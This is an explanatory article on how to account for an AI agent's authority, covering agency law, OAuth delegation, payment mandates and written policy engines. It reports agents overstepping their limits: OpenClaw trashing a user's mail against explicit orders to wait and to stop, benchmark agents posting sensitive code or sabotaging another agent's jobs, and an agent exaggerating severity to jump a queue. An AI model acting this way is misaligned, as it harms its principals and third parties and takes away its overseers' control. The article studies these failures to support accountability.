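# Accountability for autonomous actions: explaining an AI agent's authority in terms the affected person can check

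## What it means to account for an agent's authority

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools, such as sending a message or making a payment, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. An account of the agent's authority explains what allowed it to take a particular action, using claims that a doubter can test against evidence. Such accounts were fairly easy to give for older software, because its access rules were exact. But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that an agent built on a language model mostly receives its limits in ordinary sentences, which are ambiguous.

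In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started clearing the inbox anyway. Yue's screenshot, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and twice more ordering the agent to stop in the next two minutes, while it kept issuing commands to trash old mail. She stopped it by running to the computer that hosted it and killing its processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages.

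Yue then asked the agent whether it remembered her telling it to wait. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, its reply began, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent apologized and said it had now saved the rule to its memory.

This is a complete confession, but it explains almost nothing. Yue thought that her large inbox had triggered compaction, in which OpenClaw condenses older parts of a long conversation because a model can process only so much text at once, and that the condensed version left out her instruction. If she is right, the agent was not working from a remembered rule when it deleted her mail. Her later question restated the rule, and a language model could have written the whole admission from that question. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes the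 instruction as surviving compaction but becoming less clear. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes the agent as ignoring the rule. The admission is consistent with all three accounts. The condensed text that the model was working from at the first deletion would help show which one is right.

Even that text might show why the agent went ahead, but it would not show why the agent was able to. According to Tom's Hardware, the instruction to wait existed only in the chat. Apparently nothing checked for Yue's approval before the model's commands ran on the mailbox.

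### Three questions about one action

People tend to confuse the questions of what the agent did, why it chose to do it, and what allowed it to do it. The inbox case shows how easily an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

A command log and the trash folder will usually show what the agent did, but why it did so is much harder to establish. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers developed existing methods of explaining models mainly for static ones, and that these methods fall short when a system plans and acts over many steps. Asking the model does not solve this, because the reason it gives may not be what produced its decision.

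An account of an agent's authority explains what allowed an action. It covers facts outside the model, namely what the principal delegated, what the controls permitted, and when. It does not have to explain the model's reasoning, just as a bank can show that a clerk had authority to approve a loan without knowing what the clerk was thinking.

A *grant* is the principal's act of giving the agent authority, and the record of that act. The *scope* of a grant is its limits: which actions, on which objects, up to what amount, until when. Yue's grant covered reading the inbox and making suggestions, but not deletion until she agreed to it. An *affected person* is anyone the action touches, whether the principal or someone who delegated nothing. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) mentions an agent that made an unauthorized call to a bank to file a complaint.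 The bank had an interest in knowing on whose authority the agent was calling.

An action is *permitted* if the system's controls let it through, and *authorised* if it falls within the scope the principal granted. Yue's deletions were permitted but unauthorised. In another of Vogel's cases, an investor asked an assistant to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table, which cost him a $200 cancellation fee. That booking also seems to have been permitted but unauthorised.

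Zhang and colleagues tested how often agents exceed their authority when the controls allow it. They built 286 tasks and deliberately left the controls open, so that an agent could always take an out-of-scope action but never needed to in order to finish the job. They ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, inside three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did at least one thing outside its scope. The share was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so a finished job is no evidence that the agent kept to its limits. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the out-of-scope action did direct harm and 20.8% where it did none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

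The tasks behind the 19.2% were derived from 44 documented cases in which agents had overstepped, and each puts the agent under some pressure to do so again, so the figure is not a rate for everyday errands. But the judges looked only for out-of-scope actions that the researchers had listed beforehand, so they would have missed any others. Even so, the result is enough to show that an operator can't account for an agent's authority just by showing that the system allowed the action.

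### Answering to someone, and acting for someone

The idea draws on two older bodies of thought, the first of which concerns accountability in general. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, an auditor, a superior or a journalist, and it need not be the party that delegated the task. Accountability in this sense means answerability, so publishing information is not enough, because that obliges nobody in particular to scrutinise it. Yue could question OpenClaw, but OpenClaw could not face consequences. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties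 and that software cannot. The actor who owes the account therefore has to be a person or an organisation, normally whoever operates the agent or set it to work. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, used the phrase "accountability laundering" for companies that refuse to accept this and answer complaints by blaming the algorithm. Ahmed (2026) reports her talk in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

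The idea of authority comes from agency law, the law of people who act for others, which distinguishes two kinds. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants the act done. This covers details that nobody spelled out. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who wants a document to arrive by 10 a.m. and allows up to $100 for delivery. An agent who pays $95 for a carrier it thinks more reliable, when a $75 service was available, is probably still within its authority, but spending $150 would exceed it. Apparent authority depends instead on what a third party reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. It can bind a principal who never gave the agent any actual authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*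 (2025), a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, adds that apparent agency can never arise solely from the alleged agent's own acts, so an agent's assurance that it is authorised is not enough without evidence from the principal's side.

It is doubtful that any of this law applies directly to software. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement as its Reporter, regards AI agents as instruments of the people who deploy them, because agency in law is a relationship between two persons. Mik (2026) agrees in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, but is less keen than DeMott to borrow even the doctrine of apparent authority. Mik argues that a customer dealing with a shop's chatbot may never think of the bot and the shop as two parties, and that if the bot is a tool, the shop using it is liable without the doctrine. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit has called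 one company's AI agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", though only in interpreting a computer-access statute.

The distinction between actual and apparent authority is still useful. An account of an agent's authority concerns the equivalent of actual authority, which is what the principal in fact granted. A third party who relied on appearances may have a good claim against the principal even where the account fails. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape liability typically argue that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its limits. Assessing either argument requires evidence of what the principal granted.

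### The five claims

A full account of authority makes five claims about a single action:

1. Someone with the right to do so made a grant.
2. The grant was in force when the agent acted.
3. A named rule, model or person permitted the action.
4. The action lay within the scope of the grant.
5. Nobody has altered the record on which the other claims rest.

A claim is *checkable* if a person who trusts neither the agent nor its operator can test it, directly or through someone acting for them. Testing through a representative counts because most people cannot read a log or verify a signature, and because logs often contain other people's data that an auditor is allowed to see but a complainant is not. An operator's word does not meet this definition, however sincere, and neither does the agent's confession to Yue, though it may well have been true.

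*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list of questions for auditors: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. That audit starts from a stated policy. An account of authority must also show what gave the policy its force, so the list above begins with the grant.

Someone who doubts an agent's authority needs to see the grant, know who made it, and have some reason to believe that person was entitled to make it. A signature can show who made the grant, but entitlement is harder to establish. Under the Restatement, an individual can act as principal only where they would have had the capacity to act in person, and some acts nobody can delegate. Sometimes two parties both have a say over the same thing. Perplexity's browser agent shopped on Amazon inside customers' accounts, with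 the customers' consent but against Amazon's wishes. According to the JOLT Digest, a federal district court distinguished a user's consent from a platform's authorization, and in March 2026 it ordered Perplexity to stop. In August the Ninth Circuit set that order aside, on the ground that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Even a perfect record of the customer's consent would not have shown which court was right.

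Checking whether the agent's authority was in force mostly means comparing when the grant began, when it was due to expire, whether and when the principal withdrew it, and when the agent acted. Under the Restatement, a revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it, so the record needs to show when a withdrawal arrived as well as when the principal sent it. Yue's three orders to stop show why. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told her afterwards that OpenClaw has a plain "stop" message hard-coded into it. Each of her messages contained other words. A human assistant would have had notice at 6:01, but whether the software did depends on how it handles incoming messages. Vogel describes a similar, less dramatic failure, in which someone testing an assistant received a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected her account.

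An account of an agent's action has to identify who or what permitted it, and "the system allowed it" does not. If a written rule permitted the action, a checker can run the rule again on the same inputs. If a model did, the checker needs the model's version, its input and its output. If a person did, the checker needs evidence of what that person saw before agreeing. The record should also include refusals. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, rewrites the message and gets a human's approval on the second attempt. If the log shows only that the email was sent, a checker cannot tell whether the agent was never blocked or worked its way around a rule. On the published facts, a record of Yue's deletions could not name anyone or anything that approved them. The agent was able to make them simply because it had access to the mailbox.

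When the limits on an agent's scope are explicit, someone can check an action by comparing it with them. A $150 payment, for example, exceeds a $100 limit. Limits written in ordinary sentences need interpretation, and the interpreter may get them wrong. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by writing out, for each task, the instruction, what would count as finishing it, and which actions fell outside it. A human annotator then agreed with their automated judge on 97% of a sample of 100 runs. This is good evidence that people and models can agree on whether an agent exceeded its limits once those limits are written out, but not that they would set the same limits themselves.

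There is a third possible result besides "inside" and "outside". Nian and colleagues call a rule undecidable when the record lacks a field that the rule depends on. For example, if the rule requires prior approval and the log has no place for approvals, the other entries can't show whether the agent complied. An honest account reports this as undetermined, and an affected person should not accept it as a pass.

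Nian and colleagues sort records into four grades of protection against tampering. In the lowest grade, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. The second grade allows additions but no deletions or reordering. In the third, each entry is tied to its neighbours by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it. Records in the highest grade are signed, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the system that produced them. Only this grade clearly meets the definition of checkable. Protection matters more when incidents go undiscovered for long, because someone has time to alter the log. In a public list of 59 agent incidents that Vogel cites, the median incident took 70 days to come to light. However, even an unaltered entry may have been false when the system wrote it.

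### Authorised and still wrong

An action can still be bad even if the operator can establish all five claims. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within scope, and a true and complete account of the agent's authority would show a valid grant, a $500 limit and a $450 payment. The user would still have paid $25 more because the agent was disloyal in a way that agency law forbids for human agents. None of the five claims covers the deal with the seller, so the user would have to learn about it some other way.

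Principals also grant authority they should not. A careless principal who sets no price limit has little ground for complaint when the agent pays $31 for a dozen eggs. A malicious one may authorise an agent to injure a stranger, but no grant of authority makes that lawful. Whether or not the stranger has a legal right to an explanation, a sound account at least rules out the defence that the software acted on its own, and shows the stranger who gave it the authority, so they can direct their complaint to that person.

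An agent can also exceed its authority without causing harm, which is easier to overlook. Zhang and colleagues open with an invented user, Emily, whose agent was supposed to recommend emails for deletion but deleted some itself. They were all promotions, and she lost nothing she wanted. Her agent's account of its authority would still fail on scope, as Yue's agent's would.

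## Recording what the person delegated

Explaining an agent's authority starts with what the person granted. In Yue's case, the part of the grant that mattered was a sentence in a chat. Online services have long had a firmer way to record a grant. When someone lets an app into an account they hold elsewhere, the two services usually follow a standard called OAuth, which gives the app a signed, limited token instead of the person's password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, concludes that OAuth already suits agents working inside one organisation while the user waits, but may fall short when they run unattended or move between organisations.

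### From login to token

Suppose a traveller, Marta, wants an agent to book a trip through a travel site. The agent sends her browser to the login page of the site's issuer, the server that hands out tokens. She enters her password there, so the agent never sees it, and the issuer lists the permissions the agent requested. If she consents, the issuer sends back a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for a token. The agent must also produce a secret whose hash it sent at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.

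RFC 8693, an extension to OAuth from 2020, added a field called "act", short for actor, which names whoever is acting for the principal. Marta's token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss":   "travel-login",
  "sub":   "marta",
  "act":   { "sub": "trip-agent" },
  "aud":   "travel-bookings",
  "scope": "flights:book hotels:book",
  "limit": "600 USD",
  "exp":   "Friday 18:00"
}
```

The issuer ("iss") vouches that the trip agent is using the authority of Marta ("sub", for subject). The "aud" field identifies the service that should accept the token, and "exp" gives the expiry time, which a real token stores as a count of seconds. The spending limit is an extra field that the issuer and the booking service would have to agree on, because ordinary scopes cover kinds of action, not amounts.

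When the agent tries to book a $180 hotel room on Thursday, the service checks the issuer's signature on the token, confirms that the token is intended for that service, and compares the action, price and time with the token's fields. It should also check who is presenting the token, since anyone who copies a plain token can use it. The issuer can prevent this by including the agent's public key in the token, so that the agent has to prove it holds the matching private key.

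The issuer signed this token, not Marta. If she later denies having consented, the token shows that the issuer recorded her consent. This is good evidence against the agent, but weaker evidence in a dispute between Marta and the travel site, because the site runs the issuer.

The agent's name in the token, "trip-agent", might also not lead back to any company. South describes how the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, let any program register itself with a server and obtain credentials, which produced large numbers of anonymous clients. A name also doesn't show which model was running. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model and to its measured behaviour, so that nobody can quietly swap the model behind a trusted name. It also proposes binding each agent to a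 responsible human for a limited time.

### An agent on the person's own login

Marta could instead give the agent her password, or let it use a browser where she is already logged in. The site's records would then contain only "marta". South reports that services often can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, and that agents operating a screen bypass the checks on tokens.

As a result, neither Marta nor the site can show whether she made a booking herself. The agent can technically do anything she can do on the site, and she may have to change her password or end her own sessions to shut it out. Tokens don't always avoid the problem, because RFC 8693 also allows impersonation tokens, which don't identify the actor.

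An agent may use its user's login because the site offers no other way in. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an account holder may use an automated proxy. Platforms with that power can shut out useful agents to protect their business, which reduces investment in building and using agents, while leaving the choice to users puts some of the security and privacy risks on other people. As a compromise, they propose that a platform may not refuse an agent merely for being automated if it meets verifiable requirements such as explicit authorisation, revocability and an audit trail. This rule would give agents a reason to identify themselves, though the argument for it rests on an economic model, with simulations that they call illustrative.

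Delegation is even harder to record when an agent serves a whole team. Marta's token can hold only one principal, but an agent in a shared chat channel may take orders from ten people with different permissions. South found no popular protocol that supports this.

### Passing authority down a chain

Agents also hand parts of a job to other agents. Nobody should be able to pass on more authority than they hold, so each scope has to be a subset of the one before. If S₀ is everything Marta may do on the site, S₁ what she grants the trip agent, and S₂ what the trip agent grants a hotel agent, then S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀. Suppose she allows the trip agent to delegate, and it does:

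| | Marta to trip agent | Trip agent to hotel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Book flights and hotels | Book hotels |
| Limit | $600 in total | $250 |
| Ends | Friday 18:00 | Thursday 12:00 |
| May delegate further | Yes | No |

On Thursday at 11:00 the hotel agent can book a $240 room. At 13:00 it can't, although Marta's own grant still has more than a day to run. It can't book a $150 flight at any time. If the trip agent had mistakenly written $900 into the hotel agent's grant, a service that read only that grant would accept a $700 room, so the service has to look at the whole chain. For each link it needs to establish that:

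- the party handing over authority is the one that received it in the link before, and its signature is valid;
- it had permission to delegate;
- the new scope and end time fall within the old ones;
- nobody had revoked the grant.

At the end of the chain, the service also checks that the agent making the request holds the key named in the last grant.

RFC 8693 lets an issuer record a chain of delegation by nesting one "act" field inside another, with the current agent outermost. But the earlier agents are listed for information only, and services must ignore them when deciding on access. The list is also only the issuer's statement that the handovers took place, since the agents that made them don't sign it.

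*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys credentials that use cryptography to enforce narrowing. One kind, the macaroon, lets any holder add a restriction. The holder hashes the restriction together with the macaroon's current signature, keeps the result as the new signature and discards the old one. The next holder can't remove the restriction because they can't reverse the hash. But verifying a macaroon requires the issuer's secret key, so an outsider has to rely on the issuer. If every delegator instead signs its own link with a private key, anyone with the public keys can verify the chain, which suits an affected person much better.

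Neither design helps if the original grant was too wide. Zhou and Zhang note that some systems have a model choose the scope by matching permissions to the meaning of the task. The model may get the scope wrong, and the cryptography only guarantees that later agents can't widen it.

Narrowing does not track total spending either. Suppose the trip agent has already paid $410 for Marta's flight. The hotel agent's $240 room is within its own $250 limit and within the $600 in Marta's grant, and every signature is valid, yet the trip would cost $650. Somebody has to keep a running total. Even a running total can fail if two requests arrive together and both are checked against the old balance. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) points out the same weakness in ordinary company payments and proposes reserving the money before releasing any credential to spend it.

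Revocation has a similar weakness. If Marta withdraws her grant on Wednesday, both signatures remain mathematically valid, and a service that checks only signatures and dates will still accept a booking on Thursday morning. Short-lived tokens limit the damage. If tokens last ten minutes and can't be renewed after she withdraws, the agents have at most ten minutes left, though a long job then needs a steady supply of new tokens. Alternatively, the service can ask the issuer each time whether the grant is still in force. Blackburn and colleagues adjust this check to the risk, accepting a recent cached answer for a routine payment but requiring a live check for a risky one.

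Withdrawing Marta's grant should normally cut off the hotel agent too, unless somebody else has authorised it. VERA, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang cover, represents grants as a graph and preserves a shared agent's access while at least one independent path to it remains valid. Anyone explaining the hotel agent's authority would therefore have to state which path it was using.

### Grants tied to one purchase

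The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, goes further than a login token by tying the agent's authority to a particular purchase. It records that authority in signed *mandates*. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy these items, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them.

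Suppose Marta asks a shopping agent to buy a certain tent if the price falls below $200. The agent drafts *open* mandates, which contain the conditions, an expiry time and the agent's public key. It passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen where Marta reads the conditions and signs. The protocol forbids this screen from using a language model. A week later, a merchant offers the tent for $185 and signs a description of the checkout. The agent then writes *closed* mandates for that purchase, each linked by a hash to the merchant's description. It signs these with its own key and sends them with the open ones.

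The merchant confirms that the hash matches the checkout it offered and tests each of Marta's conditions on the purchase. The company that holds her card details tests each of her conditions on payment, and only then releases a payment credential. Each sees only the conditions it needs. If Marta is present when the offer comes in, she can approve the closed mandates herself, so no open ones are needed. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a specification for using the mandates in online shops, places the merchant's signed terms inside the checkout mandate, so the mandate's signature also covers the merchant's.

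In a dispute, a checker recomputes the hashes and matches the mandates to the signed receipts that the merchant and payment processor returned. If everything agrees, the bundle is evidence of what Marta and each company saw. This is nearly all the evidence that the first four claims of an account require. Marta's signature is also better evidence of her consent than an issuer's record.

AP2 does not always require Marta's signature, though. A verifier may instead rely on a list of trusted agent providers, in which case the evidence that she agreed is an assurance from the company that supplies her agent. The protocol also does not specify how the agent turns her request into conditions. If she asked for a two-person tent and the agent left out the size, her only protection is to notice the omission on the screen before she signs.

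To prevent one open mandate from being used for several purchases, the specification also forbids the shopping agent from presenting it again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But the specification elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker, and one merchant has no obvious way of knowing what another has accepted. The current version doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another or the rules for storing and retrieving the evidence.

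### Who was entitled to grant it

Marta can authorise spending her own money, but when a company's agent pays an invoice, the supplier's bank may want to know whether the employee who set up the agent had the right to do so. *Provable Authority* addresses this question, which login tokens and payment mandates mostly leave unanswered. Its authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells the system they describe, and the paper presents a design without an independent test.

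The design starts from a versioned record of who in the organisation may act, in what role, for what purpose, up to what amount and with whose co-approval. An employee with authority under that record can grant an agent part of that authority. The grant gets its own entry, which identifies the employee, the version of the organisation's record then in force, the permitted counterparties and amounts, and whether the agent may delegate. For each payment, the system hashes the full details, including payer, payee, account, amount and currency. A single-use credential then authorises only the payment with that hash, so the credential would not work if the bank account changed after approval.

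An auditor may need the version number years later. If a finance director had authority over $50,000 payments in March and lost it in June, an auditor checking an April payment needs the record as it stood in April. The record can still be wrong about the organisation. If the board never approved the finance director's powers, even a perfectly preserved entry would not show that.

### Proof without disclosure

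A company may not want to show its internal limits to every supplier. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026), Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose using a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. An agent could prove that an $8,000 order is within its limit without disclosing that the limit is $50,000.

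The supplier sees a public statement, x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t). Here id is a fingerprint of the agent's secret key, h_q a hash of the request, h_c a hash of the circumstances, and pid the identifier of one version of the policy, while n is a number for one use only and t a time. The agent keeps w to itself, which includes its key and the $50,000 limit. The proof establishes that the agent knows some w for which four things hold together:

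R(x, w) = BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

That is, the key matches id, the request matches h_q, the circumstances match h_c, and the policy returns "yes" on all of this data. Each condition rules out a different misuse. Without BindRequest, for instance, the agent could attach the proof for its $8,000 order to a different order. The supplier also has to remember which values of n it has seen, or the agent could send the same order twice.

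The idea works in a prototype, but the prototype leaves out the hash of the circumstances, and the model covers one agent dealing with one gateway, not a chain. The relation as defined also doesn't tie the $50,000 limit to whoever granted it. Unless the policy requires a signature on the limit, the agent could prove things about a number it made up. The proof also covers only the request, and Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat showing that the agent's later action matches that request as an open problem.

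A proof of this kind gives a supplier quick assurance, but an affected person who contests the order may need to see the limit and the policy, which the method is designed to hide.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the payment industry was working on several overlapping projects, mostly drafts and early versions. In April the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced a working group on how agents authenticate themselves and work on payments by agents. *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as the starting points for the payment specifications. The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, says the two are complementary, in that AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent and Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify that consent as evidence.

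Neither gives the card industry a shared running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases may stay within the limit and the fourth may exceed it, even though the payment credential is still valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. On 1 September, EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, published a draft framework for "Intent Services", open for comment until the end of that month. It proposes a common record of what the consumer authorised, which payment companies could register and look up. Such a record could solve the budget problem, but it would also show a person's standing instructions to more companies.

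These efforts are unlikely to merge soon. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reported on an attempt to make the protocols work together. In October, PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advised merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that every agent needs a verifiable identity, a defined scope and an authority that a real person can withdraw, and he lists all of this as work still to be done. A person disputing an agent's purchase today may therefore find signed mandates, an ordinary token, or only their own login in the merchant's records, depending on the companies involved.

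### What a valid grant leaves out

All these records work best when the limits are amounts, dates and named actions. When the limits are written in ordinary sentences, a valid token does not show that an action served the request. For example, a token that lets an agent write to a calendar is equally valid whether the user asked the agent to move a meeting or only to look for conflicts.

AuthorizationBench measures what agents do in that gap. Zhang and colleagues found agents overstepping in about a fifth of runs on its tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but along the way it uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The sandbox allowed the post even though nobody had authorised it.

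The researchers made 242 of the 286 tasks by changing one feature of an existing task at a time, such as the setting or the kind of pressure on the agent. Across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness, the rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% and did not correlate with how often the agent finished the job. More reasoning made no overall difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%), so a defence aimed only at attackers would miss much of the overstepping.

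Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, but they did not randomly assign agents to consult the user, so consulting may not have caused it. The simulated user also always answered and always refused out-of-scope proposals, which most busy people would not do consistently.

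The tasks have other limits. They are short, with a five-minute deadline, and come from incidents reported publicly in English. Two annotators reviewed only 35 of the tasks.

A narrower token would have prevented some of the failures. With permission to read the forum but not to post, the agent could have fixed the error without leaking anything. A narrower token does not help when the task requires the permission that the agent misuses. For example, an agent needs permission to delete emails even if the person has approved only some of them for deletion, and common permissions can't be limited to those emails.

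Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied that situation with two agents on a shared system for releasing software. Each agent had a written assignment to one release, while its account could cancel jobs in either. An agent could finish its own release on time without touching the other's, and the only way to set the other back was to interfere with it. Kanchi varied whether the agents were competing, whether the prompt listed interference among the available actions, and whether it spelled out the payoff. When the prompt did not list the action, no agent interfered in any of 12 conditions with 52 episodes each, although the tool was available throughout. When it did, the number of episodes with interference, out of 52, was:

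| | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competition, payoff unstated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No competition, payoff stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competition, payoff unstated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competition, payoff stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The permissions were identical in every experimental condition, so a check of the agents' credentials would have returned the same result for all of them. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes where older models interfered nine times in ten. But the reasons they gave were mostly about harm to the other agent, not about whose job it was, so their restraint is weak evidence that they would avoid overstepping where it does no visible harm.

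Kanchi argues that organisations can't rewrite permissions for every task, because assignments change by the hour. Yet in the experiment, a written per-task record of ownership let a simple program identify every violation without guessing at anyone's intent. In a second simulation, with two agents handling security incidents, a rule-based monitor and a model acting as judge each blocked all interference with the other agent's incident. Neither caught an agent that exaggerated the severity of its own incident to jump the queue. That action was within its assignment, but it still delayed the other agent.

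Writing the assignment down assumes that people agree on what an instruction covers. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave 156 short scenarios to three computer-science students and ten models. Each scenario has an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the respondent chooses whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In 12 matched pairs, the only change is whether the user requested that action or something narrower, as in the calendar example. Removing the request cut every model's rate of acting by at least 78 percentage points. The students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in 8 of the 12 cases the majority still chose to take the unrequested action.

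The panel had only three students, and their views may not be typical. Still, their disagreement means that a stored instruction may not settle whether an action was in scope, even when everyone agrees on its wording.

The models were also less cautious when they had to do the work themselves. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and all ten models stopped to ask the user less often than they had when judging a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A model's answer about what it would do is therefore poor evidence of how it will act. In a separate test, three of the models received explicit written rules and applied them almost perfectly. Their balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of case equal weight, was at least 97.3%.

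## When a written policy decides

The models in Pochampally's last test applied explicit rules almost perfectly. An ordinary program can apply such rules exactly, and anyone with the same rules and facts can repeat its work. A *written policy* is a set of explicit rules, fixed before the action, that a program applies the same way each time. If such a policy permitted an action, the explanation of what permitted it can be just as exact.

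### From request to outcome

An *enforcement point* intercepts each action the agent proposes before it reaches a tool and sends it to a *decision point*. The decision point compares the action with the rules and the known facts and returns an outcome. The enforcement point then allows or blocks the action. Both terms come from XACML, an industry standard for access rules that Chowdary and Sural (2026) describe in *EXTree*.

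Many decision points return only "allow" or "deny", but an agent often needs a third outcome, "ask a person". In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) describe an agent whose access token lets it issue refunds up to a limit. A refund within the limit may still need a manager's approval, and the token can't show whether it does. Their framework therefore combines the token with rules from the agent's owner and from the site where the agent acts. The strictest verdict applies, so a manager can't approve a refund that the token rules out.

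Suppose a shop runs a refund agent under this policy:

```
refund-policy, version 7

returned-item   ALLOW  if item_returned = yes
                       and amount <= price_paid
large-refund    ASK    if amount > 100
bank-dispute    DENY   if dispute = open
```

The program starts from "deny". A match on the returned-item rule changes this to "allow", and a match on the large-refund rule changes "allow" to "ask a manager". If the customer has already asked their bank to reverse the payment, the bank-dispute rule matches and the outcome is "deny" whatever else matches. Two customers, Ben and Carla, ask for refunds:

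| | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Amount requested and price paid | $80, $80 | $140, $140 |
| Item returned | Yes | No |
| Bank dispute | None | Open |
| returned-item | Returned, and 80 ≤ 80: match | Not returned: no match |
| large-refund | 80 > 100 is false: no match | 140 > 100: match |
| bank-dispute | None open: no match | Open: match |
| Outcome | Allow | Deny |

The policy allowed Ben's refund because he had returned the item and asked for no more than he paid. This satisfied the returned-item rule in version 7, and neither of the other rules applied. Every part of that explanation comes from the evaluation. An auditor who runs version 7 on the same facts must get "allow" again, and can change one fact at a time to see which mattered.

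The auditor needs the version of the owner's rules that was in force at the time of the decision, as with the finance director's payment powers. The framework from Kaul and colleagues therefore records the version and a hash of the rules with each decision.

If the policy fully states what the shop meant to grant, any action it allows is also authorised. But the shop may have left out a restriction. Version 7 does not stop the agent from refunding Ben's $80 twice, and the evaluation would explain the second refund just as it explains the first.

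### Conflicts, default denial and missing facts

Carla's request matched one rule that called for a manager and another that called for a denial, so the policy needed a fixed way to settle conflicts. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, has only "permit" and "forbid" rules. A matching "forbid" overrides every "permit", and if nothing matches, the answer is "deny". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's evaluator works this way and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies the language to agents' tool calls, where a rule can refer to the tool's parameters and the agent's OAuth token. Cedar has no "ask a manager" outcome, so the shop would have to add one.

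Along with its decision, Cedar reports any errors and the *determining policies*, the rules that settled the matter. For an approval, these are the "permit" rules that matched. For a denial, they are the "forbid" rules that matched, or an empty list if no rule matched. A customer whose only problem was not having returned the item would get a denial with no rule listed. Carla's report would list only the bank-dispute rule. If the shop passed this on to her, she might withdraw the dispute, apply again and get another denial because she still has the item.

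Open Policy Agent, a widely used general-purpose policy engine, lets whoever writes the policy decide what it returns, such as a bare yes or no or a list of every rule that failed. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes Oathpost, a system that runs Open Policy Agent alongside a second engine and reports "pass", "fail" or "not applicable" for every rule. A result for every rule is a much better starting point for an explanation than a bare yes or no.

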